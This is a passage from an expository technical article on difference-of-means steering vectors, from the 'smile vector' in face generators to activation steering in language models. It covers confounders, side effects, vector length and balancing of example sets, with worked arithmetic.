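# Difference-of-means steering vectors, from the smile vector to language models

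## Representations as vectors, and what adding one does

A difference-of-means steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a neural network's internal state, pushes the output towards a chosen attribute, such as smiling in a picture of a face or positive sentiment in a piece of text. Computing one takes a positive set of examples that have the attribute and a negative set that lack it. The network turns each example into a list of numbers, and the vector is the average list for the positive set minus the average list for the negative set. Researchers first did this with image generators in 2015 and 2016, and later with language models. The best-known vector from the image work is the "smile vector". These vectors are easy to compute, but it is harder to know what they represent, because any other property that differs between the two sets also affects the averages.

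A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes another. A photograph enters as pixel values and a sentence as numbered fragments of words. A vector with d entries fixes a point in d-dimensional space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map, so representations have distances and directions between them. Subtracting one point from another gives the displacement between them. The dot product of two vectors, which multiplies matching entries and sums the results, is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

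### Latent vectors in image generators

In an image generator, a part of the network called the decoder turns a fairly short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. Many generators also have an encoder, which turns a picture into a latent vector. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) describes encoding a photograph of a face as a latent vector, then decoding that vector into an approximate copy of the photograph. Altering the vector before decoding it produces an altered face.

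A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. For each training image, the encoder computes a range of plausible latent vectors, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from a vector drawn at random from that range. Training also keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that a vector drawn at random from that distribution should decode into a believable picture.

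A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces images as a decoder does, and a discriminator, with no encoder. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) turns 100 random numbers into an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

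The missing encoder has a practical consequence. With an encoder, a researcher can feed in thousands of labelled photographs and average the latent vectors that come back. Without one, the researcher has to generate pictures from random latent vectors, pick out those that show the attribute, and average the vectors that produced them. (Some later adversarial networks do include an encoder, and White used one of these.)

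Not every latent vector decodes into a good picture. White points out that a vector of 100 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve nearly always has a length close to 10. The midpoint between two such vectors has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the average length in training, and White's examples show that pictures decoded from there are worse. Steering carries the same risk, because adding a large enough vector moves the representation far from those the network was trained on.

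### Activations in language models

A transformer language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, it picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again.

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, a term that *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al.,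 2021). Finally, the model converts the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities.

An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer and, in a language model, at a given token. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, each activation in the residual stream has 1,600 entries. An image generator has one latent vector per picture, whereas a language model with 48 layers computes 960 residual-stream activations for a prompt of 20 tokens, so anyone who wants to average activations or add something to them must first choose the layer and the tokens.

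Every layer works by adding to the residual stream, so a researcher who adds a vector there performs the same operation as a layer. Turner and colleagues run the model up to a chosen layer, add a scaled vector to the activations that enter it, and then run the remaining layers, without changing the model's weights. Later layers respond to the addition because the residual stream is their only input. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, found that earlier layers wrote features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out.

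### Attributes as directions

One fixed vector can have a similar effect on many different inputs, and the usual explanation begins with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined the vectors that a language model had learned for individual words and found regular offsets between them. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, a second paper from the same group that year, restates the famous example in which the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", so a single direction seems to represent gender.

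The evidence for this example is weaker than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one. The usual scoring is also lenient, because it excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Without that rule, the closest word to a sum that starts at "king" and moves only a little may be "king" itself. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accept that the test is flawed but still find real regularities with better measures. They separate two properties that the test conflates. The first is whether offsets from countries to capitals point in a similar direction even for mismatched pairs, such as France with London and China with Ottawa. The second is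 whether a regular transformation links each country to its own capital. A difference of two averages needs only a shared direction between the classes, which is the weaker requirement.

The general claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis: networks represent attributes as directions in the space of their activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write one version of it as a sum,

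h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the input. If activations were built like this, adding the vector for a concept would add the concept.

The hypothesis that features are linear directions is false in its strongest form. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that all features are linear directions from the claim that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the first claim. Language models represent the days of the week around a circle, for instance, which takes two dimensions and so can't be captured by a single direction. The second claim is nearly unfalsifiable, since a defender can always reply that it didn't cover the failed case. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one body of data at a time. The choice of feature can matter a great deal, as shown by a network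 that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations distinguished black discs from white, the labels a human would try first, with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

Zhang and McCoy also point out that a plain sum of concepts cannot record order, because the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same digits and would get the same vector. They propose that networks bind each item to its position before summing. Replacing 1 with 5 in second place then produces the same displacement whatever the other digits are, but the same replacement in third place produces a different one. In small networks that copied or reversed digit sequences, analogies based on replacements in the same position came out right 99.2% of the time, with the question's own sequences left among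 the possible answers. By analogy, a vector that captures an attribute in one role within a sentence need not capture it in another.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified model that next-token prediction and gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions together favour linear representations of concepts. Lee and colleagues object that the result covers only the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find steering most effective in the middle layers. For the layers that people usually steer, the support for the linear representation hypothesis is therefore empirical and comes case by case.

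### The difference of means and its two uses

With h for a representation, either a latent vector or an activation, the difference-of-means vector is

v = mean of h over the positive set − mean of h over the negative set.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for language models and calls the result DiffMean. It is also called difference-in-means or the mass-mean direction. "Steering vector" is a broader term for any vector added to a network's activations to change the output, however it was found.

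In a made-up two-dimensional example, the positive examples have representations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and the negative examples have (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). Then v = (5, 2) − (2, 2) = (3, 0). The second entry varies among the examples but has the same average in both sets, so it is 0 in v.

The vector has two uses. One is to add it:

h′ = h + αv.

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the attribute. With α = 1, the negative example (1, 2) moves to (4, 2), among the positives. We can also use v to score an input by taking the dot product of h with v. White did this with faces, taking a high score as a sign that the face was smiling. In the toy case, (1, 2) scores 3 before the addition and 12 after it.

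Adding αv always increases the score by α times the squared length of v, whatever the network or vector, so that rise is not evidence that steering works. Whether the output changes depends on what the later layers do with the new activation. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between the formation of a representation, when the attribute can be read from the activation, and its use, when the rest of the network relies on that representation to produce its output. A score can provide evidence of formation, but testing use requires an intervention.

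*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the two uses also require different mathematical objects. Suppose an engineer rewrites the toy network to store the first entry at ten times its old size, and adjusts the next layer so that the network's outputs stay exactly the same. The displacement between the two means is now (30, 0), but a vector whose dot product with the new activations gives the old scores would have to be (0.3, 0). A difference of means is by construction a displacement, which is the kind of object addition requires. How well it works for scoring depends on the coordinates the network happened to learn, and training a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from activations, can produce a quite different vector.

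### Isolation

A steering vector is usually considered to work if adding it changes the output in the desired way, as when a vector for concision makes a model's answers shorter. Isolation is a stricter condition, which requires that adding the vector change the intended attribute and nothing else. Showing the desired change takes one measurement, but isolation is a claim about every other property of the output. A single side effect refutes it, and finding none supports it only for the properties measured.

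The requirement that adding a vector change "nothing else" shouldn't be taken too literally, since a smile also raises the cheeks. Lee and colleagues describe a version of the condition, due to Kiho Park and colleagues, in which the intervention must leave alone those concepts that could have varied independently of the target. Under this version, a smile vector may raise the cheeks but may not change the apparent sex of the face.

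*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two standards are in practice. The researchers computed difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three open-weight models, and steered only with those that reliably changed their own target (52, 52 and 47 of them), so every vector they used had already passed the ordinary test. A second language model then scored the steered outputs on all 67 behaviours, using a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the effects come from these particular vectors rather than from disturbing the model in general. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern,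 a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so much of what looks like dozens of separate side effects is a change in how much the model says.

Other evaluations also find side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) scores effectiveness and entanglement separately. Difference-in-means had one of the best ratios of the two for steering refusal, but it still shifted social behaviours. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), side effects generally grew as steering affected its target more strongly, and no activation method offered a consistently better trade-off than prompting. Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated measures, which is also a failure of isolation. These gains vanished or reversed when the researchers flipped the vector's sign, so the direction itself seems to carry something besides its target. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets a more practical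 goal for steering, a change in the target behaviour with "acceptable changes elsewhere". Testing for this requires measuring the target behaviour, the behaviours that should not change, and the model's general abilities over a range of coefficients.

Comparing two steering vectors is a poor way to predict whether steering one trait will change the other. Even if the vector for concision is at right angles to the vector for refusal, steering towards concision may still affect refusal. Ong and colleagues found that the best of several similarity measures accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one comes first, so it cannot predict this difference.

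## The smile vector in image generators

The smile vector began with a test of whether the arithmetic of "king" and "queen" would also work on pictures. Radford and colleagues trained their adversarial network on about 350,000 face crops from the web, with no labels for expression, sex or anything else. From the faces it generated, they picked out three smiling women, three women with neutral expressions and three men with neutral expressions. They averaged the latent vectors within each group and computed

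y = mean(smiling women) − mean(neutral women) + mean(neutral men).

The generator turned y into a picture of a smiling man. Adding random numbers between −0.25 and 0.25 to the entries of y gave eight more vectors, which produced similar faces, so the result did not depend on the exact value of y. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced only a noisy overlap of faces, because eyes and mouths do not line up from one picture to the next.

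The first two terms of the sum are a difference-of-means vector with three examples in each set. Both sets contain only women, so sex has about the same average in each and mostly cancels in the subtraction. With one example per group, the sum gave unstable results. Two faces that differ in expression usually also differ in hair, lighting and angle, and subtracting one from the other keeps all of these differences.

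A smiling man is weak evidence for a smile vector. White later noted that analogies of this kind are symmetric, since the terms can go in any order. We can read y as neutral men plus a smile, or as smiling women plus the difference between men and women. The "turn" vector from the same experiments is better evidence, because one vector worked on faces that weren't used to compute it. Radford and colleagues computed it from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, then added fractions of it to new random faces, whose heads turned. They called the effect reliable, but they judged it from pictures and gave no success rate.

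### Averaging over labelled photographs

Hand-picking samples limits the method to small sets. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, avoided this limit with a model that, unlike Radford's, had an encoder. It joined a variational autoencoder to an adversarial network, with one network serving as both decoder and generator. An ordinary variational autoencoder compares the rebuilt picture with the original pixel by pixel, so shifting a face slightly counts as a large error even though a person would barely notice. Larsen and colleagues instead compared the two pictures' activations in a layer of the discriminator. Their model produced sharper faces than a plain variational autoencoder.

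They trained it on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses, bangs and pale skin. They used only the photographs for training, not the labels. Afterwards they encoded every photograph, computed the difference of means for each attribute, and added it to the latent vectors of the faces they wanted to edit. About 48% of the faces in CelebA are smiling, so a smile vector computed from the full collection uses roughly 97,000 photographs of smiling faces and 105,000 of other faces, while Radford and colleagues used three images for each average.

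When Larsen and colleagues added the vector for bangs to different faces, the new hair matched each person's own hair in colour and texture. Adding the same vector changed the pixels differently for each face because the decoder computes the picture from the whole latent vector. They also warned that this "very simple method" would have problems with highly correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their own edited faces, being a man and having a moustache already went together, which they attributed to correlations in the dataset.

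Much smaller sets also gave visible results. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) made an eyeglasses vector from 1,000 CelebA photographs with eyeglasses and 1,000 without, and made a smile vector in the same way. As they raised the smile vector's coefficient from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a man's smile grew steadily. Subtracting the vector from a smiling woman's image changed the shape of her mouth. Again judging by eye, they reported that the other attributes stayed the same.

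Hou and colleagues also computed vectors for 13 attributes and measured how similar they were. The vector for "attractive" correlated positively with the one for makeup and negatively with the one for "male", while the smile vector had little correlation with most others. They took this as a sign that the latent space agrees with human understanding. A weaker conclusion is that it agrees with the labels in CelebA. If the photographs labelled "attractive" are largely those labelled as showing makeup, the two averages come from overlapping sets, and the vectors will be similar for that reason alone.

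### The name and the public service

Tom White, a lecturer in design at Victoria University of Wellington, coined "smile vector" as shorthand for the result of Larsen's subtraction. By June 2016 he was running a Twitter bot, @smilevector, that applied the vector to photographs of celebrities. According to the university's *Turning that frown upside down with creative coding*, the bot checked whether the person was smiling, then added a smile or removed the existing one. It presented the change as an animation in which the eyes also crinkled and widened.

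The bot added the same displacement to every latent vector, and the decoder generated a mouth to suit the face. White had not yet explained this method when Engadget's *Twitter-bot plasters creepy smiles on celebrities' faces* (2016) wrongly guessed that the bot looked for a similar grin, then cropped, resized and morphed it.

In White's strips of faces, a negative coefficient removes the smile and a positive one adds it. Using a single vector for both assumes that removing a smile is the exact reverse of adding one, and subtracting the vector also reverses any confounder in it. When the bot removed smiles, it also made faces look more male, because women in CelebA smile more often than men. White had to rebalance the photographs before averaging them.

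At a machine learning conference later that year, visitors could make their own attribute vectors from two photographs of themselves. *Neural Puppet* (White, 2016) describes subtracting one photograph's latent vector from the other's and applying the difference to other faces. Single-example arithmetic had failed for Radford and colleagues, who needed to average examples to remove features unrelated to the attribute. Each visitor's two photographs showed the same person in the same place, so most of those features were identical and cancelled in the subtraction.

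### Length, and how far a vector can push

White found that two random latent vectors each have a length of about 10, but their midpoint has a length of about 7. This drop is expected when each vector consists of 100 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each entry then has an average square of 1, so the squared length is close to 100 and the length close to 10. At the midpoint, each entry is the average of two independent numbers and has an average square of 1/2, so the squared length is close to 50 and the length close to 7.

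White's remedy was to travel along an arc instead of a straight line. With θ for the angle between the vectors p and q, and t running from 0 to 1, the points on the arc are

[sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] p + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] q.

Two random vectors in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint of the arc is about 0.71p + 0.71q, whose length is again close to 10. White's pictures from the middle of the arc were clearer than those from the middle of the line.

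The formula solves the problem for blending two faces, but not for adding a smile vector, which usually makes the latent vector longer. Suppose the latent vector z has length 10 and the smile vector v has length 4 and is at right angles to z. With a coefficient of 1, the sum has length √(100 + 16), or 10.8, which is about one standard deviation above the average in training. With a coefficient of 3, the length is √(100 + 144), or 15.6, about eight standard deviations above the average. A decoder can't be expected to produce good faces from a vector that long, whatever v represents.

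Length may also explain part of the instability that Radford and colleagues saw. With one example per group, y combines three independent latent vectors, so it is about √3 times as long as an ordinary one (17 instead of 10, on White's scale). Averaging three examples per group shortens each group's vector by a factor of √3, which brings y back to ordinary length. Larger groups would have made y too short. Adding the difference of means to the latent vector of one actual face, as Larsen and colleagues did, avoids the length problem because the averages serve only as a displacement and are not decoded themselves.

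A latent vector of the right length can still fall in what White called a "dead zone", a region that the chosen distribution covers but the encodings of the training photographs don't. White recommended staying close to the encodings of real photographs.

### The vector as a classifier

White found the edited pictures striking but wanted a number to compare vectors and models by. He turned the dot-product score into a yes-or-no classifier for each of the 40 attributes, in a variational autoencoder (VAE) and in a generative adversarial network (GAN) with an encoder. Accuracy averaged 86% for the VAE and 84% for the GAN, compared with 87% for a supervised network trained on the labels. White's figures for the supervised network match those Hou and colleagues list for LNets+ANet, a system from the researchers who published CelebA.

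On these averages, subtracting two means does almost as well as supervised training. But most of the 40 attributes are rare, and a classifier can score highly on a rare attribute by always answering "no". Only 2.3% of the faces are bald, for example, so "not bald" is right 97.7% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would average 81% accuracy, based on the share of positive labels that *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) lists for each attribute. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2016) reports 80% for the same method on the CelebA test set. White's 86% is therefore only about five points better than always giving the more common answer.

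The table separates the seven attributes with a positive share between 38% and 51% from the 33 more lopsided ones. The seven are smiling, attractive, mouth slightly open, wearing lipstick, high cheekbones, male and heavy makeup. The averages in the two middle rows are calculated from the published figures for individual attributes.

| Attributes | Always the commoner answer | Vector, VAE | Vector, GAN | Supervised network |
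|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 52% | 87% | 68% | 92% |
| Seven near-balanced | 55% | 79% | 72% | 90% |
| Other 33 | 86% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| All 40 | 81% | 86% | 84% | 87% |

On the 33 lopsided attributes, all three methods do about as well as the constant answer, so including these attributes brings the methods' averages closer together but reveals little about the vectors. For double chins, necklaces and pointy noses, the VAE's accuracy equals that of the constant answer to the nearest percentage point. On the seven near-balanced attributes, the VAE scores 79% and the GAN 72%, compared with 55% for the constant answer. The vectors therefore carry information about these attributes, but they are not close to the supervised network, which leads the VAE by 11 points and the GAN by 18. Of the seven VAE vectors, the smile vector is the most accurate, so White's favourite example is an unusually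 good one.

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare attributes, so a vector for one may still be useful even if it improves accuracy only a little. One network that Zhang and colleagues tested missed 50.5% of moustaches and wrongly reported one on 1.1% of the other faces. Because only 4.1% of faces had moustaches, its accuracy was still about 97%. After they gave the rarer answer more weight in training, the network missed only 3.4% of moustaches but wrongly reported one on 8.1% of the other faces. Its accuracy fell to about 92%, although most people looking for moustaches would prefer it. White's comparison would have been much more informative with separate error rates for faces with and without each attribute.

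The labels are also unreliable. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same faces. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and their agreement on high cheekbones was essentially random. Wu and colleagues also estimated that about 20% of CelebA's "mouth slightly open" labels and about 2% of its closed-mouth labels are wrong. If so, someone who judged every mouth correctly would agree with only about 89% of the labels. The supervised network agreed with 92%, so it had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes. Such mistakes also affect a difference of means, because a mislabelled photograph goes into the wrong average.

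The GAN is less accurate than the VAE mainly on attributes that involve the expression of the lower face. Its accuracy is 11 points lower for an open mouth, 13 for high cheekbones and 19 for smiling, but within two points of the VAE's for "male", lipstick, makeup and "attractive". Yet White's strips of faces gaining and losing a smile came from this same GAN. The vector evidently changed expressions that it could hardly detect, so its accuracy as a classifier was a poor guide to how well it would edit images. One possible reason is that classifying a photograph depends on the encoder, which may lose the expression, whereas adding the vector depends on the generator.

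### Image editing after the smile vector

Within months, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) applied the subtraction to a network's activations instead of latent vectors. In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, they used VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They recorded its activations at three layers for faces with and without an attribute, subtracted the averages, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations of a new face. VGG-19 has no decoder to turn activations back into an image, so they adjusted an image's pixels step by step until its activations matched the modified ones.

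Upchurch and colleagues wrote that the vector must isolate the intended change, because if the positive set contained older people than the negative set, the vector would also age the face. To avoid this, they computed a separate vector for each face, averaging only the 100 photographs in each set that shared the most attributes with it. They compared their method with AEGAN, an adversarial autoencoder that also edits faces by adding vectors. A group of 136 paid judges picked the picture that better showed the attribute while keeping the person recognisable. They preferred the new method by 12 to 1 overall and by about 21 to 1 for smiles. Each verdict combined both criteria, so the ratio can't show how much of the advantage came from better smiles and how much from better-preserved faces. The two methods also differed in the network, the matching and the way they produced the picture, so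 the study doesn't isolate the effect of the averaged vector.

Generators improved quickly after that. Glow, a 2018 model from OpenAI, could run in reverse to give the exact latent vector of a photograph, and OpenAI again found attribute directions by subtracting averages. Nvidia's StyleGAN, from the same year, first converted the random latent vector into an intermediate one that was easier to edit. InterFaceGAN, a well-known method for editing StyleGAN images, took its directions from trained classifiers instead of subtracting averages.

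Diffusion models, which later became the usual image generators, make a picture by removing noise from a random starting point over many steps. This complicates steering because the same layer runs at many noise levels, and its activations change from step to step. Many of these models use a U-Net, a network that compresses the picture into a narrow middle layer and expands it again. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Kwon and colleagues showing that this middle layer, called h-space, supports linear edits much as the older latent spaces did. The 2026 paper also notes that h-space methods mostly edit one given image at a time.

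Averaged directions were still used in image generators in 2025 and 2026, both as working tools and as baselines for newer methods. *Steering Fields* (2026) describes the difference of means as the usual way to compute a fixed steering direction. The paper replaces this fixed direction with one that depends on the current state of the image and how far denoising has progressed. It also lists alternatives to steering for image editing, including models that follow written instructions and methods that alter the network's attention.

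A fixed vector also acts on every picture, including those that don't need changing. White's bot avoided this by checking for a smile first. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested the problem in DMD2, a one-step diffusion model. The goal was to blur only pictures that contained a chosen concept, as a harmless stand-in for suppressing unwanted content. The experiment used 32 prompts about the concept, versions of those prompts with a request for blur, and 32 unrelated prompts as controls. Contrastive activation addition, a difference-of-means method from work on language models, blurred pictures with and without the concept equally. Adjusting the vector's strength to each input preserved the unrelated pictures better, but the blur still usually spread across the picture instead of staying on the object. The test covered only 16 new prompts of each kind.

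*SHIFT* (2026) uses the difference of means directly, with prompts in place of labelled photographs. Each pair is a neutral prompt and the same prompt with the concept added, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". The researchers run both prompts through a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model built from the same kind of layers as a language model, and average the differences between the activations for the text. Because both prompts mention an elephant, the researchers don't need to count how often elephants and cyberpunk occur together in a dataset. They compute the vector at the first denoising step and reuse it for all the others, although they could compute a different one for each step.

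## What averaging keeps and what it cancels

The elephant prompts in *SHIFT*, White's rebalanced photographs and the 100 neighbours that Upchurch and colleagues picked for each face are all meant to make every attribute except the intended one cancel in the subtraction. A simple model of how a network builds its representations shows when the other attributes cancel and how much of them remains when they don't.

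### The additive model

Suppose that a representation is a constant, plus a fixed vector for each attribute the example has, plus noise:

h = c + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ + ε.

Here aₖ is 1 if the example has attribute k and 0 if it doesn't, and uₖ is the contribution of attribute k. The noise ε is everything else that varies from one example to the next, and it averages to zero in both sets. This formula is the sum of concepts from the linear representation hypothesis, with a constant and noise added. Attribute 1 is the intended one, say smiling.

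Now average h over the positive set. The constant stays as it is. Every example is smiling, so u₁ appears in full. If a fraction P(k | with) of the smiling faces have attribute k, then the average contains that fraction of uₖ. The negative set works the same way, except that u₁ is missing:

mean over the positive set = c + u₁ + Σ P(k | with) uₖ

mean over the negative set = c + Σ P(k | without) uₖ

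The sums run over all attributes other than the first. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

v = u₁ + Σ [P(k | with) − P(k | without)] uₖ.

The constant always cancels. Another attribute cancels if it is equally common in the two sets, however common it is. If 90% of the smiling faces and 90% of the other faces wear glasses, glasses contribute nothing to the smile vector. If the shares are 90% and 60%, the smile vector contains 0.3 times the glasses vector, so adding it also partly adds glasses. An attribute like this is a confounder, and the difference in brackets is its weight.

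The same formula covers the choice of negative set, which is easy to overlook. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasts between an attribute and its absence from contrasts between an attribute and its opposite. If the positive set holds cheerful reviews and the negative set holds gloomy ones, then gloom has a share of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so its weight is −1 and v = u(cheerful) − u(gloomy). Adding this vector to a neutral text adds cheer and also subtracts gloom that wasn't there. The researcher may want that, but using neutral reviews as the negative set would have given a different vector.

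Wrong labels shrink the attribute's contribution to v. Let m₊ be the share of the positive set that lacks the attribute and m₋ the share of the negative set that has it. Then v contains (1 − m₊ − m₋)u₁ instead of u₁. Wu and colleagues put these shares at about 20% and 2% for CelebA's "mouth slightly open" label, which gives a factor of 0.78. If the mistakes are unrelated to the other attributes, all the other weights shrink by the same factor, so the vector keeps its direction and a larger coefficient compensates. Mistakes that depend on another attribute are worse, because they make that attribute a confounder.

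### White's counts

White published the shares needed to apply the formula to two possible confounders of the smile vector. Each cell in this table is a percentage of all the faces.

| | Male | Not male | Mouth open | Mouth closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (48%) | 17% | 31% | 36% | 12% |
| Not smiling (52%) | 25% | 27% | 12% | 40% |

Among smiling faces the share of men is 17/48, or 0.35, and among the others it is 25/52, or 0.48. The weight of "male" is therefore 0.35 − 0.48 = −0.13. For an open mouth the weight is 36/48 − 12/52 = +0.52. With just these two confounders,

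v = u(smile) − 0.13 u(male) + 0.52 u(open mouth).

Subtracting v removes a smile, closes the mouth about halfway and adds 0.13 of "male", the side effect White noticed in the bot's pictures.

The size of the side effect depends on the length of uₖ as well as its weight, so even a weight of 0.13 can produce a noticeable change. Sex goes with differences in almost all of the face, while a smile changes only a few parts, so u(male) may be longer than u(smile). If it were three times as long, the stray component would be about 0.4 times as long as u(smile). Attributes that go with sex, such as lipstick and beards, have their own weights, which push in the same direction.

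White's table of CelebA faces gives smiling rates of 17/42, about 40%, for men and 31/58, about 53%, for others. White's text reports these rates as 42% and 58%, but those are the table's column totals, the shares of faces that are male and not male. The gap is therefore 13 points instead of 16, and White's conclusion still holds.

Hou and colleagues' vectors for "attractive" and makeup may have been similar only because their positive sets overlapped, and the formula shows how strong this effect can be. White's counts for smiles and open mouths happen to be symmetric, so the open-mouth vector contains 0.52 of u(smile) and the smile vector contains 0.52 of u(open mouth). Even if the network represented the two attributes by vectors of equal length at right angles, the two difference-of-means vectors would have a cosine of (0.52 + 0.52)/(1 + 0.52²), or 0.82, where 1 means the same direction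 and 0 means a right angle.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this pattern in two image classifiers trained on CelebA. They computed a direction for each attribute using a least-squares fit whose solution is proportional to the difference of means. Attributes that often occur together got similar directions, with "smiling", "mouth slightly open" and "high cheekbones" forming one cluster. They also computed a direction for "wearing necktie" in an image generator, and adding it to faces produced moustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties.

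### Balancing the sets by replication

White's remedy for the male bias was to replicate photographs until the sets were balanced. If each smiling man counts 31/17 times, or about 1.8, men make up half of the smiling set. If each unsmiling man counts 27/25 times, they make up half of the other set too. The weight of "male" is then zero. Replication works because the method only ever sums the latent vectors, so copying a photograph is the same as giving it more weight. The result equals

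v = ½ (smiling men − unsmiling men) + ½ (smiling others − unsmiling others),

where each term stands for the mean of its group. Each bracket compares faces of the same sex. Radford and colleagues had in effect used only the second bracket, with three women on each side.

White also balanced the photographs for smiles and open mouths. These are linked because most people who smile for a camera open their mouths, whereas White attributed the link between smiling and sex to how the photographs were sampled. Balancing still breaks the link as long as the collection has some closed-mouth smiles and some open mouths without a smile. If no photograph showed one attribute without the other, no weighting could separate them. After balancing, White could vary the smile and the mouth separately on one face.

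Balancing matters even more when the edited pictures serve as evidence. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) edited faces along attribute directions to test whether a smile detector reacted to attributes that should be irrelevant, such as facial hair. If the beard direction had also changed the smile, the detector would have been right to react, but its reaction would have looked like bias. They therefore balanced smiling and "male" across the two sets before computing each direction, though they took the directions from a trained classifier rather than from averages.

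Replication needs a label for every attribute it balances. Under the additive model, equalising each attribute's share separately is enough. Equalising every combination would be infeasible for CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs and 40 labels that allow more than a trillion combinations. Many attributes also have no label. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that, for text, topic, style and length can enter the vector, and that hidden imbalances may survive deliberate balancing.

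### Making the contrast artificially

White's blur vector was confounded by brightness, which CelebA does not label. Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry pictures. To counter this, White computed a blur vector from CelebA's labels for blurry photographs and subtracted it from every latent vector before decoding. The pictures became sharper, but also brighter. White thought this happened because the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call a dark picture blurry. Without brightness labels, White could not balance the blurry and sharp groups for brightness.

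White then made a positive set by applying a standard blurring filter to many training photographs. The new blur vector was the difference between the mean encodings of the blurred copies and the originals. To White's eye, subtracting it sharpened the pictures without brightening them.

Both sets now contain the same people in the same clothes under the same light. P(k | with) and P(k | without) are therefore equal for any attribute the filter doesn't change, including attributes nobody has thought of. Balancing by labels ensures this only for the labeled attributes. The drawback is that the vector represents whatever the filter does. White's second vector represents one kind of computed blur, which may not match the blur of a moving subject or a badly focused lens.

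Few attributes can be added to a photograph with a simple filter. White needed labelled photographs for the smile vector because no such filter turns a neutral face into a smiling one. Upchurch and colleagues used the same method to fill holes in pictures. Their positive set was complete photographs and their negative set was the same photographs with a region blanked out, so the difference of means represented the missing region. Pairs are easier to make with text, since a writer or a language model can change one word and keep the rest, but they still need care. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age vector computed from prompts about young women and old men, which changed the person's sex along with their age.

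### Matching by similarity

Upchurch and colleagues could not make pairs of photographs that differed only in a smile or a beard, so they averaged only the photographs most like the face to be edited. They measured likeness by counting shared attributes, using predicted values for 73 attributes. If the face belongs to an older man with glasses, nearly all the photographs in both sets show older men with glasses, and those attributes cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

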